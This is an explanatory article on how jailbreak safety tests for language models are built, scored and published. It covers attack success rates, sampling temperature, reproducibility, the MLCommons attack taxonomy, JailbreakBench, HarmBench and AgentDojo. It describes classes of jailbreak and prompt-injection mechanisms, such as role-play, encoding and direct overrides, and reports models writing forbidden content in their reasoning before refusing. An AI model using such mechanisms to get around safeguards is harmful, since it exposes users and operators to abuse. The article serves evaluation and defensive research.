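# Publishing the Methods and Attack Categories of Language Model Safety Tests: Benefits, Reproducibility and Misuse

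## What a language model safety test consists of

A language model safety test checks whether a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gives harmful help when asked. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. Some tests present such requests plainly, and others disguise or reframe them, as people who want harmful help also do. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block.

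Whoever runs a safety test has to decide how much of it to publish. Other researchers need the details to check the result. But attackers can use some of the same details, and developers can use them to raise a model's score without making it safer.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a publisher of detective novels runs a chatbot for its readers. The chatbot must not reveal the murderer in any novel or give out answers to the publisher's prize crossword. A tester wants to know how well it follows these rules.

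The tester starts with ten base requests, five for the name of a murderer and five for a crossword answer. A base request is a harmful request in plain words, before any attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, calls it a seed prompt. The tester then turns each base request into two attack prompts, making twenty in total. One sets the request inside a role-play, and the other writes it in a simple code.

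The system under test consists of everything that shapes the chatbot's answers: the model, any filters around it, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the settings for generating text. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the response in a jailbreak test as a function of both the prompt and these settings. Two testers who send the same words to the same model under different system prompts are testing different systems.

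The model responds to each prompt, and a judge decides whether the response counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into classes) or another language model. Even a simple rule such as "the response gives away the secret" leaves some cases unclear. If the secret is a murderer's identity, the chatbot may name the wrong person, or refuse to answer and then give a strong hint.

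Say the judge finds that the chatbot gave away one secret in ten when asked plainly, and that the attacks went as follows.

| Successful attacks | Role-play | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murderers | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 10 |
| Crossword answers | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Both | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 20 |

The attack success rate is 6 in 20, or 30%. But if the one success in code revealed a murderer that role-play had already revealed, then at least one attack worked for five of the ten base requests, and a tester who counts requests can report 50% from the same responses. Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading because published rates usually give the share of goals that attackers reached, not the share of attacks that worked. The rate also depends on the number of tries. A one-shot rate uses one response per request, while a best-of-K rate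 counts a request as a success if at least one of K responses is harmful.

MLCommons defines the Resilience Gap as the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share under attack. Here that is 90% minus 70%, or 20 percentage points. This figure separates the effect of the attacks from the unsafe responses the chatbot would have given anyway.

### Kinds of harm and kinds of attack

The rows of the table are hazard categories, which group the harms a response could enable, and the columns are attack categories, which group attacks by mechanism. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as independent dimensions, since an attacker can try many mechanisms on each hazard and reuse them across hazards. Some of the many competing lists of attacks sort them by outcome instead.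 A label such as "policy evasion" then covers both role-play and encoding, so a developer cannot tell from the result which defence failed.

MLCommons published a full-scale version of the grid in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied twelve attacks to 264 base requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and ran the test on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. They later dropped one attack from the results because the judge could not handle it. Under attack, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell slightly for sexual content, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and encoding tricks did so less than 15% of the time.

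The judge in that benchmark is a set of language models working in stages. It uses two scales from 0 to 2 to score whether each response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether the response gives usable help. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. To check the judge, Maple and colleagues had people label 859 responses. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88 on their reliability measure), and one reviewer labelled the rest. Against these labels, the judge passed 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as harmful.

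Those error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and caught most of the harmful ones would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% for any system, but the overall rate under attack was 18.65%. The labelled sample was evidently harder to judge than the full run, so the size of the error in the published figures is unknown.

### How a model chooses its words

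The same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next, because most systems choose their words partly at random. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities, here in the form given in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015):

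p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, the sum runs over all the tokens, and T is the temperature, which controls how often the model randomly picks a token other than the most likely one. Suppose the detective chatbot has three candidates for the first word of its answer: "Sorry" with a score of 2, "The" with 1 and "Well" with 0. It opens with "Sorry" 67% of the time at T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 51% at T = 2.

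Each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next set of scores, so one early draw can determine the verdict. An answer that opens with "Sorry" will probably go on to refuse, and one that opens with "The" may well continue with the murderer's name.

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the token with the highest score at every step. This is called greedy decoding, and in principle it involves no randomness. At higher temperatures, a tester can fix the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, so that a second run makes the same draws as the first.

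Setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the seed does not guarantee identical text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the output of models accessed over the internet still varies at temperature 0, and *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) cautions that the seed options of companies such as OpenAI make identical output likely but not certain. In a test of refusals, Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that some verdicts changed between runs even under greedy decoding.

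### Three ways to check a result

Researchers can check the 30% result in three ways. The tester can run the same twenty attack prompts on the same chatbot again (repeatability). A second laboratory can obtain those prompts and run them itself (reproducibility), or it can write its own requests and attacks and see whether role-play still succeeds more often than code (replicability). These terms are used in *Artifact Review and Badging*, published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing.

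Other writers use these words differently. ACM itself swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in 2020 to match other sciences, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes one author who holds that "reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them", which is close to the reverse of ACM's present usage.

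The definition of reproducibility affects what an evaluator must publish. Under ACM's definition, reproducing a result means using the original authors' materials. For a jailbreak test these include the attack prompts, so the public cannot reproduce the result if the evaluator withholds them. Replication remains possible, and *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) ranks it higher as evidence because a finding earns more trust when it survives deliberate changes to the experiment. That reasoning is fair when the new test agrees with the old one, but when they disagree, nobody without the original prompts can tell whether the prompts, the judge or the system caused the difference.

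The definitions are even harder to apply to commercial models, because operators keep changing the models. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) found that re-running earlier studies on such models fitted neither of ACM's categories. Testers cannot see some of the changes. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) studied one of these, the current date, which many systems insert into the system prompt without showing the user. Changing only this date on nine open models moved accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by up to 14 percentage points. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two runs on the same day always gave identical scores, but scores on one science test varied by up to 4 points over a week. These tests measured accuracy rather than safety, but the hidden date also precedes harmful requests.

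Exact agreement is therefore too strict a standard. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* proposes a looser one, under which two runs of the same procedure need only match to within a small deviation. For a safety test, the workable version is that others who follow the published method get the same result within a stated error.

### What an evaluator can publish

A test produces eight kinds of material, listed here roughly from least to most revealing. The last column gives the choices Maple and colleagues made for the MLCommons benchmark.

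| Material | What a reader learns | Choice in v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | Which harms the test covers | Published |
| Attack categories | Which mechanisms it uses, in general terms | Published, without the specific attacks in each category |
| Protocol and settings | How the evaluators chose requests and systems and ran them | Procedure published, detailed attack configurations withheld |
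| Results | How often systems failed, and where | Overall figures for each system; figures by hazard and by attack category only as averages over all systems |
| Judge | How a response becomes a verdict | Stages, scoring rules and error rates published; component models and their prompts withheld |
| Code | How to produce the attacks automatically | Withheld |
| Attack prompts | The exact wording | Withheld |
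| Harmful responses | The harmful content itself | Withheld |

Harmful responses come last because they can do damage without a model, whereas an attack prompt does damage only when someone runs it on a model that complies. The order of the other components depends on the reader. The judge's internal prompts are of little use to a criminal, but a developer could use them to tune a model to score well with the judge, so Maple and colleagues withhold them. Results range from a single percentage to a log of every prompt. Between the two is a breakdown of each system's results by attack category, which an attacker could use to choose which mechanism to try on which product.

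Evaluators can give vetted reviewers access to withheld material on set conditions, an arrangement called controlled access. One MLCommons member organisation has reviewed the attack code in this way. An evaluator can also divide the base requests into a public practice set and a test set kept private so that developers cannot train models on it. MLCommons does this for its general safety benchmark, although the 264 base requests in the jailbreak test came from the public set.

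Evaluators disagree about where on this list to stop, and they hold three main views:

- **Publish everything.** Evaluators should release the whole test, attack prompts included, so that anyone can run it again and check the result; JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark, makes open release a condition of submission.
- **Publish the method and withhold the attacks.** Readers should get enough to judge how the evaluators reached their result, while the prompts and code go only to reviewers under controlled access, as at MLCommons.
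- **Restrict the most dangerous tests.** Where a success could help someone cause mass casualties, even the method and the detailed results should go only to a small vetted group, whatever evaluators do with the rest.

An evaluator can hold the last view together with either of the others. Maple and colleagues partly adopt it for weapons of mass destruction, where they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all the systems they test.

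## How attack categories are specified

Evaluators who keep their attack prompts private usually still publish the prompts' categories. Readers then have to use the categories to judge what the test covered, and a team trying to build a comparable test has little else to work from.

A list of attack names alone is a poor way to specify attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) found one attack under 29 different names in 376 papers. The attack, usually called GCG, is an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply. Grouping the names helps only if each attack fits into one group. MLCommons' first jailbreak test, described in *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues), used groups such as template-based, encoding-based and optimisation-based attacks. The first label describes what a prompt looks like, the second how its text is represented,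 and the third how the attacker found it. If a search program finds a template and then encodes it, the result belongs in all three groups.

### Scope, categories and placement rules

In February 2026 MLCommons replaced these groups with a taxonomy, a tree of categories that branch into narrower ones. Maple and colleagues set it out in the methodology paper known as Jailbreak 0.7, which gives rules for choosing and sorting attacks. MLCommons said the paper was not a benchmark release.

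The taxonomy deliberately covers only attacks that consist of a single English text prompt an outsider could type into the system. It excludes attacks carried out over several turns of conversation, tampering with a model's training, break-ins to the surrounding software, and instructions hidden in documents or web pages that the model reads (indirect prompt injection). Maple and colleagues argue that if a test mixes jailbreak prompts with other attacks, such as poisoned training data, evaluators cannot tell which one caused a failure.

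Limiting a test to single prompts makes its scope clear, but the score is then a poor guide to how a model holds up in conversation. The technology company Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. Attack success ranged from 2% to 65% with single prompts and from 8% to 88% over several turns. When the attacker could continue the conversation, attack success rose by more than 54 percentage points for two models but fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models. Stating that a test used only single prompts at least warns readers not to treat its score as a measure of how a model performs in conversation.

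The taxonomy classifies attacks within its scope only by how the attacker manipulates the prompt, regardless of the attacker's goal or the harm that might follow. It has four families, each with two categories.

| Family | What the attacker manipulates | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Spelling or wording, while keeping the meaning | Plain edits; edits designed for reuse |
| Encoding abuse | How the text is represented or formatted | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
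| Overt carriers | The open instructions or persona around the request | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | How the parts of the prompt fit together | Content framing and deception; assembly from fragments |

The eight categories divide again into seventeen leaves, the narrowest classes in the tree. The plain edits category, for example, has one leaf for changing individual characters and another for rewording a phrase or sentence.

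Rules for defining categories and assigning attacks to them make this taxonomy more than a list. Each branching point has a single stated criterion, which for plain edits is the size of the edit. If one branch split by the attacker's intent and the next by the format of the prompt, a new attack could fit under both. Each attack must go in exactly one leaf, because an attack placed in two would count twice and make a test look broader than it is. Each leaf must also describe prompts that someone could run. "Indirect reasoning abuse" fails this requirement because no one can build a test set from it.

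Maple and colleagues condensed all this into six requirements and scored eight other frameworks against them. None of the eight met more than three, while their own framework met all six. This is unsurprising, since they wrote the requirements for the benchmark they were building, and it mostly shows that the other frameworks had other purposes.

The paper's own tree also has a weakness in how it separates plain edits from reusable edits. The distinction depends on whether a person altered one prompt by hand or a program looked for changes that work on many prompts. Both categories include paraphrases, so a labeller who sees only a reworded request may be unable to tell which kind it is. Yet the paper elsewhere requires that placement depend only on what is observable in the prompt. A second team would need to know where each attack came from to apply the split reliably.

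The last part of the specification covers which attacks to run, since every mechanism can be worded in endless ways. Tier 1 contains the mechanisms on which the benchmark reports results, and Tiers 2 and 3 contain others for wider research. The target for MLCommons' October 2026 benchmark was at least one leaf in each category. A test can meet this target for all eight categories and still leave nine of the seventeen leaves untried.

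### Building and checking the taxonomy

Maple and colleagues built the tree in eleven stages. After fixing the scope, they searched academic databases and curated lists on GitHub for attacks that became public between 2015 and 2025. They included only papers that described an attack in enough detail to classify it. They used a separate route to add attacks that had suddenly become prominent, for instance through press coverage or security advisories, and recorded these apart from the main collection.

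They then drafted a tree from existing knowledge and tried to place every collected attack in it. When an attack fitted two leaves or none, they first tightened the definitions. They split or merged categories only if that failed, and after each change they placed the whole collection again. If an attack still fitted nowhere, they could add a trial branch, which they kept only if it made the tree more informative and still sorted attacks by mechanism.

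The work stopped when a full pass found no branches to add, split or merge, every leaf contained at least one real attack, and every attack belonged to exactly one leaf. The tree also had to stay small enough for people to use.

This is a real check, but it was easier to pass than it sounds. The team had already excluded studies that lacked the detail needed to place an attack unambiguously, and it set aside prompts in which no single mechanism dominates, so the remaining attacks were easier to place. The people placing them could also revise the definitions as they went.

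It is harder for outsiders to reach the same answers from the written definitions alone, and Maple and colleagues call such agreement a prerequisite for meaningful analysis. Iyer and colleagues measured agreement on a different and much larger taxonomy, with 507 leaves. Two experts independently classified 115 attacks and chose the same leaf 70.4% of the time. In most of the disagreements, one expert accepted the existing label and the other wanted a more specific leaf in the same branch. A tree with seventeen leaves gives experts less room to disagree in this way, but it doesn't make attacks on the boundary between categories easier to classify.

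### An attack that combines two mechanisms

An attacker could ask the detective chatbot from the earlier example to play a retired inspector reminiscing about old cases, and write the request for the murderer's name in a simple code. The role-play falls under overt carriers, and the code falls under encoding abuse.

The MLCommons rule classifies a prompt by its dominant mechanism. If the story makes up nearly the whole prompt and the code hides only a few words, a labeller would probably choose role-play. If the whole prompt is in code, including the story, encoding fits better. If neither mechanism clearly dominates, the prompt has no category in the current taxonomy, which leaves such cases to a later version.

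Suppose that role-play alone worked on 5 of 10 requests and code alone on 1 of 10, as in the earlier test, and that combining them worked on 8 of 10. The published rate for each category then depends on how the labeller categorises the combined attack.

| Where the combined attack goes | Role-play | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 13 of 20 (65%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Encoding | 5 of 10 (50%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
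| Left out | 5 of 10 (50%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

On the first row, adding the code raised the successes from 5 to 8, but the role-play figure does not show this, so the publisher would conclude that encoding is a minor problem and spend its effort on role-play. On the last row, the most effective of the three attacks is missing from the results.

The security company HiddenLayer instead allows categories in its taxonomy to overlap and recognizes that prompts often combine techniques. This preserves information about the combinations, but if evaluators count each prompt under every technique it uses, the category totals no longer add up to the number of attacks. Evaluators could get most of both benefits by assigning each prompt to a single leaf for the statistics and noting any other mechanisms beside it.

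### What six public benchmarks leave untested

A fixed set of categories lets researchers check what existing tests miss. Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks did this in May 2026 for a much wider range of attacks than single-prompt jailbreaks. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract attacks on deployed models from 932 papers. It found 6,366 mentions, which the team reduced to 2,521 distinct attacks by merging duplicate names. The model then sorted most of these into the taxonomy's 507 lowest-level categories. The papers contained no examples for 106 of these categories, which the team had added from other security literature or by reasoning about possible threats. Experts who reviewed 200 of the model's classifications accepted 92%.

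The team then arranged the leaves in a grid of 24 cells. The rows give the attacker's aim and come from STRIDE, a standard list of threats in computer security. The columns give the defence that the attack bypasses. For example, persuasion bypasses safety training, and obfuscation bypasses input filters. The numbers below are counts of leaves. A tick means that at least one of six public benchmarks tests the cell, and a tick in brackets means that coverage is partial.

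| Aim | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio, video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (✓) | 108 ✓ | 125 ✓ | 53 (✓) | 0 | 13 |
| Unauthorised actions | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 ✓ | 0 |
| Data theft | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 ✓ | 13 |
| Disruption of service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The six benchmarks at least partly cover 6 of the 24 cells (25%) and fully cover 4. HarmBench, a large collection of jailbreak methods, covers the four in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test AI agents that use tools, cover the other two. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT cover no additional cells.

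None of the six covers attacks that disrupt a service. One such attack made models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while their answers stayed correct. A judge that checks for harmful content would pass those answers, so an existing benchmark would also have to measure cost and delay for adding such attacks to be useful. None of the six covers attacks on a model's internals either, many of which require access that ordinary users do not have.

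The 25% figure weights every cell equally, whether it contains 125 leaves (known kinds of attack) or one. The same benchmarks cover about 80% of the leaves. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of leaves reflects what researchers have chosen to study, which may differ from what is dangerous. That is a fair objection to the 80% figure, but it does not show that the cells are equally dangerous. Four of the eighteen untested cells contain no leaves.

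Some of the audit's broader statements contradict its own tables. It reports that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common. HarmBench shares none with the other two, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo test the same two cells. The grid also has no leaves for data theft by indirect injection, and the paper describes that cell as absent from the literature, although InjecAgent alone has 544 test cases there. The paper's statements that "no benchmark" covers disruption apply only to the six it audited, and it cites another, BenchOverflow, that measures excessive output.

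A larger difficulty is that coverage depends on whose categories are used. A test that ran all seventeen MLCommons leaf categories would be complete by MLCommons' standard, but it would fill roughly three cells of this grid, the first three in the top row, because the MLCommons scope allows only text, single prompts and harmful answers. The test's developers could therefore truthfully report its coverage as 100% or about 13%.

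### Schemes with other purposes

AI 100-2, the 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, has a broader scope than MLCommons's work. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It includes poisoned training data, theft of private information and jailbreaks. Its main purpose is to provide a common vocabulary for people who assess and manage the security of AI systems.

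Maple and colleagues list NIST among the organisations whose frameworks suit audits and risk registers but are too coarse for sorting individual prompts. The label "policy evasion" is also too coarse for this. It would be worse for a company to plan its security around the seventeen MLCommons leaf categories, because they don't cover training data or the documents its chatbot reads.

Even schemes that sort by mechanism can disagree. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) divide jailbreaks into seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. They used these families to label 1,364 Italian conversations in which the harmful intent emerges gradually, a kind of attack that MLCommons leaves out. The seven families do not map simply onto MLCommons' four, so a result reported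 "by attack family" means little unless the evaluator names the scheme and its version.

### What a category label can guarantee

Maple and colleagues argue that a taxonomy makes claims about coverage checkable. They are right about omissions. If a test has no attacks in the wrappers and schemas category, any reader can see the gap and ask about it without seeing the attack prompts.

The claim is much weaker for the categories that a test does include. Suppose the detective chatbot's tester knows two role-play attacks, one that works on 9 of 10 requests and another that works on 1 of 10. The tester could run only the first and report a 90% success rate, or only the second and report 10%. Either way, the tester could say that the test covered role-play and would have followed the placement rules. If the tester ran both and published the average, 50%, that figure would not match the success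 rate of either attack.

Attack categories in use are broad enough that naming one does not show how strong the tested attack was. In the audit by Iyer and colleagues, 60 of the lowest-level categories, or leaves, each held ten or more techniques, and the largest held 126. One leaf contains both the attack that multiplied tokens by 46 and another that made responses take 100 times as long. The published results are in different units, so they do not show which attack is stronger. The strength of a single attack can also vary with its settings, so readers could not determine it even if an evaluator named the attack.

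Evaluators can measure how much success rates vary within an attack category by running many attacks on the same models with the same requests. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with 17 attacks, nine models and 160 forbidden questions. An evaluator who withholds the prompts could still publish the number of attacks in each category and the highest and lowest success rates along with the average. Readers could then judge how far to trust the average without learning how any attack works.

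It would also require more attacks than evaluators tend to run. In the October benchmark, Maple and colleagues spread twelve attacks over eight categories, so at least four categories had only one. When a prompt was invalid, they replaced it with one from another attack in the same category, which keeps the number of prompts the same but may change the difficulty. A category score based on one attack and a few substitutes is a result for that attack, and a model that resists it may still fail against another attack in the category.

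## The case for publishing everything, attack prompts included

If evaluators publish their attack prompts, anyone can read them, run them and argue about whether the test was fair, rather than relying on category labels.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct case for publishing everything, including attack prompts. It argues that many jailbreak studies were not reproducible because they "withhold adversarial prompts, involve closed-source code, or rely on evolving proprietary APIs" (the interfaces through which other programs use a company's model). It adds that the field had no agreed standard for a successful jailbreak, and that papers calculated costs and success rates in incompatible ways.

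### How JailbreakBench works

The benchmark standardizes as much of the test as it can. It has 100 base requests, ten in each of ten hazard categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Each has a matching harmless request on the same topic, which reveals models that look safe because they refuse too much. For example, two of the four attacks in the first round of tests never worked on Llama-2, but the model also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests.

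Each submission must state its threat model, meaning what the attacker can see and do. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can see only its answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds prompts that work on one model and uses them on another. The benchmark also sets the system prompts, a temperature of 0 and a default answer length of 150 tokens.

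To choose a shared judge, Chao and colleagues tried six candidates on 300 labelled responses. OpenAI's GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama-3-70B did about equally well, agreeing with the human labels 90.3% and 90.7% of the time. They picked Llama because GPT-4 was expensive and could change. Submitters are not allowed to use this judge while developing an attack, since they might end up with prompts that the judge marks as successful even though the model still refuses.

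JailbreakBench's website says that attack prompts are "explicitly required for submissions." According to the instructions on Ecosyste.ms' *jailbreakbench* page, for each of two open models, a submitter supplies one prompt per request, 200 in all, though some entries may be blank. The submitter runs the prompts through the project's software, which records the answers and verdicts. The submitter then adds the attack's settings and uploads the file. The maintainers can inspect entries by hand and flag those with many false successes.

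Even this rule falls a little short of publishing everything, because it does not require sharing the program that found the prompts, and reporting how many queries the program needed is optional. Other people can confirm that the 200 prompts work, but they may not learn how many tries the attacker needed to find each one.

### Why its authors judged release worthwhile

Chao and colleagues shared the prompts and results with leading AI companies before publishing them. They concluded that release would be "a net positive for the community", for three reasons. The code for most jailbreak attacks was already open, so "malicious users already possess the means to produce adversarial prompts". Most of the information the prompts elicit was available through search engines. And developers could train models on the prompts to make the models more resistant.

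A small experiment for HarmBench, another open benchmark, tests the claim about search engines. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 requests from each of several datasets. The searches succeeded for 50% of the requests from AdvBench, an older collection that supplied 18 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, and for none of HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with specific background material. The claim is about half right for simple requests and wrong for requests tailored to a situation, which are closer to what a criminal would want. The claim matters because JailbreakBench publishes the models' harmful answers along with the prompts.

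Some evidence supports the training argument. After the release, the success rate of the GCG attack on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%. Chao and colleagues think this was probably because of safety patches. If they are right, publication prompted a fix, although a patch may block the published strings and miss close variants. The fix also meant that nobody could reproduce the original result on those models.

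Within two months of JailbreakBench's release, other researchers were using its attack prompts, requests and judge instructions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* entry in a database of AI tests now marks it as saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish between the systems tested. The database still offers the recorded answers under five attack methods, so researchers can score them again with a better judge.

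### HarmBench and Inspect

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) released *HarmBench* shortly before JailbreakBench, with a similar aim. They found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks. One neglected setting, the length of the model's answer, could change the success rate by up to 30 percentage points. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, more than three times JailbreakBench's default, so scores from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

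HarmBench contains 510 base requests and reports results for 18 attack methods on 33 models. No attack worked well on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one. The benchmark includes an open model trained to judge whether attacks succeeded, because closed models "can change under the hood without warning". Developers are allowed to tune their systems on 100 of the requests but not on the other 410. Since all 510 are public, this rule depends on the developers' honesty.

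Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench's code and requests, and added the attack prompts on 26 February 2024. But they left out details that could help a criminal, and released copyrighted passages only as hashes, which let software recognise a text without containing it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has released tools on a larger scale. In May 2024 it published Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. According to UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation, an evaluation combines a dataset of prompts, "solvers" that send them to the model and "scorers" that grade the answers. The software keeps a log of each run, which another team can examine.

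Inspect is still under active development, and UK AISI released *inspect-ai 0.3.271* on 26 September 2026. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors to Inspect and over 200 ready-made evaluations in a companion collection, Inspect Evals. The collection had about 70 in mid-2025, according to Abbas, Waggoner and Olive's *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. The playbook also gives guidance on the surrounding infrastructure, such as safe places to run untrusted code. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it says it had found moving tests into its partners' software "quite painful".

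Inspect supports this view less strongly than the two benchmarks do, because testers can use it while keeping their prompts private. AISI's release shows a commitment to open tools, but it provides little evidence about whether attack prompts should be open too.

### Outsiders can find errors

The general argument comes from open science, which holds that a result earns trust when people with no stake in it can check it. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who reviewed a paper on DeepSeek's R1 model, applied this to AI safety in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Unless developers share much of their process, he said, it becomes "very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks". Tunstall was talking about how companies build and test models, but the same reasoning applies to the tests themselves.

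A good example is AgentDojo, ETH Zurich's open test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. Staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) spent several days on it and fixed bugs in its standard scenarios, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported in January 2025. They also added tasks for three neglected risks, including mass theft of a user's files, and published the new version. According to the *AgentDojo-Inspect* page, published under CAISI's former name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the staff removed some low-quality tasks too, and most of the fixes went back into the original, so later users of AgentDojo had a better test.

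Publishing a judge also lets other researchers test it. Mazeika and colleagues found that HarmBench's judge beat all existing ones on their own labelled answers. Because the judge was public, Chao and colleagues could try it on a different set, where it flagged 26.8% of the harmless responses as harmful and agreed with the human labels only 78.3% of the time.

Outsiders' corrections do not always reveal errors. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of public safety datasets in which an AI system challenged labels, and a label changed only if three people all agreed. It reports flip rates of 14.67% for one dataset and 14.44% for another. But the reviewers were applying MLCommons' and OpenAI's policies, and the original labellers may have followed other rules. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) re-grades "successful" jailbreaks from four public datasets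 and explicitly describes its objections as disagreements, not proven mistakes. In one dataset, it confirmed all 77 of the successes it re-graded. Outsiders need the recorded answers to do this work, whether or not they find errors.

### Defenders can test their own systems cheaply

Attack prompts are slow to find but cost almost nothing to run. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, GCG took 20 minutes on a data-centre chip to produce one prompt against a small model. At that speed, the 200 prompts in a JailbreakBench submission would take almost three days. JailbreakBench's instructions point users to a service that charged about $0.20 per million tokens. If each prompt and its answer came to 1,000 tokens, running all 200 would cost four cents, plus the cost of the judge.

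Large developers have used such material. Google's Gemini 1.5 team used JailbreakBench's requests. In 2026 the cloud company Ubicloud ran its own tests on three open-weight models, remarking that independent safety studies of such models "barely exist". It used standardized benchmarks and an automated attacker that adapted to each model. The models sometimes refused in their final answers after writing out the forbidden content in their reasoning text. A benchmark that grades only the final answer would miss this, which matters to a company that shows the reasoning text to its customers.

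Published prompts can reveal that a system is unsafe, but passing them is weak evidence that it is safe. Chao and colleagues themselves warn that prompts found on an undefended model give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against a defended one. CAISI staff and colleagues from UK AISI wrote new attacks specifically for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tried them on AgentDojo tasks that they had not used during development. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack already in the test.

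### Small teams can take part

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), five researchers at two universities used open materials to test eight published attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests from AdvBench. One attack's success rate was 96.0% under one judging method and 2.7% under another, which should worry anyone who quotes such rates. The study did not require a large laboratory or a company's permission.

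Their small budget also limited what the study could show. They adapted the attacks to the models and computers they had, and say their figures are not meant to reproduce the original papers' scores. The models have seven or eight billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the systems most people use.

Inspect Evals began as another way for small teams to take part, since much of the collection came from volunteers. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* page, the nonprofit that maintains it now accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Others can still check the tests, report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them, but they can't submit repairs themselves.

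### Outsiders can contradict companies

DeepSeek's R1 attracted attention in January 2025 as a capable model that had been cheap to train. Within weeks, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, they took 50 requests from HarmBench and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on them. Fortune (2025) described this material less precisely, as 50 common jailbreak prompts. All 50 attacks succeeded against R1, compared with 26% against OpenAI's o1. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have weakened the model's safeguards. The test could not establish the cause because it measured only how often R1 complied.

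CAISI reached a similar result in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that the jailbreak prompts were public and that CAISI ran the model weights locally. The figures therefore don't reflect any filters DeepSeek applies to its own service.

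Open materials matter here because CAISI is not a neutral party. Its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". A reader who distrusts CAISI can download DeepSeek's weights, try public jailbreaks on them and see whether the gap appears.

Both cases are only loose examples of outsiders contradicting a company. They damaged R1's reputation, but neither involved checking a safety score that DeepSeek had published. A stronger example would be one in which a company announced a refusal rate and outsiders ran the same prompts and got a different rate. That would require the company to publish its prompts, as supporters of full publication want.

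### Costs and replies

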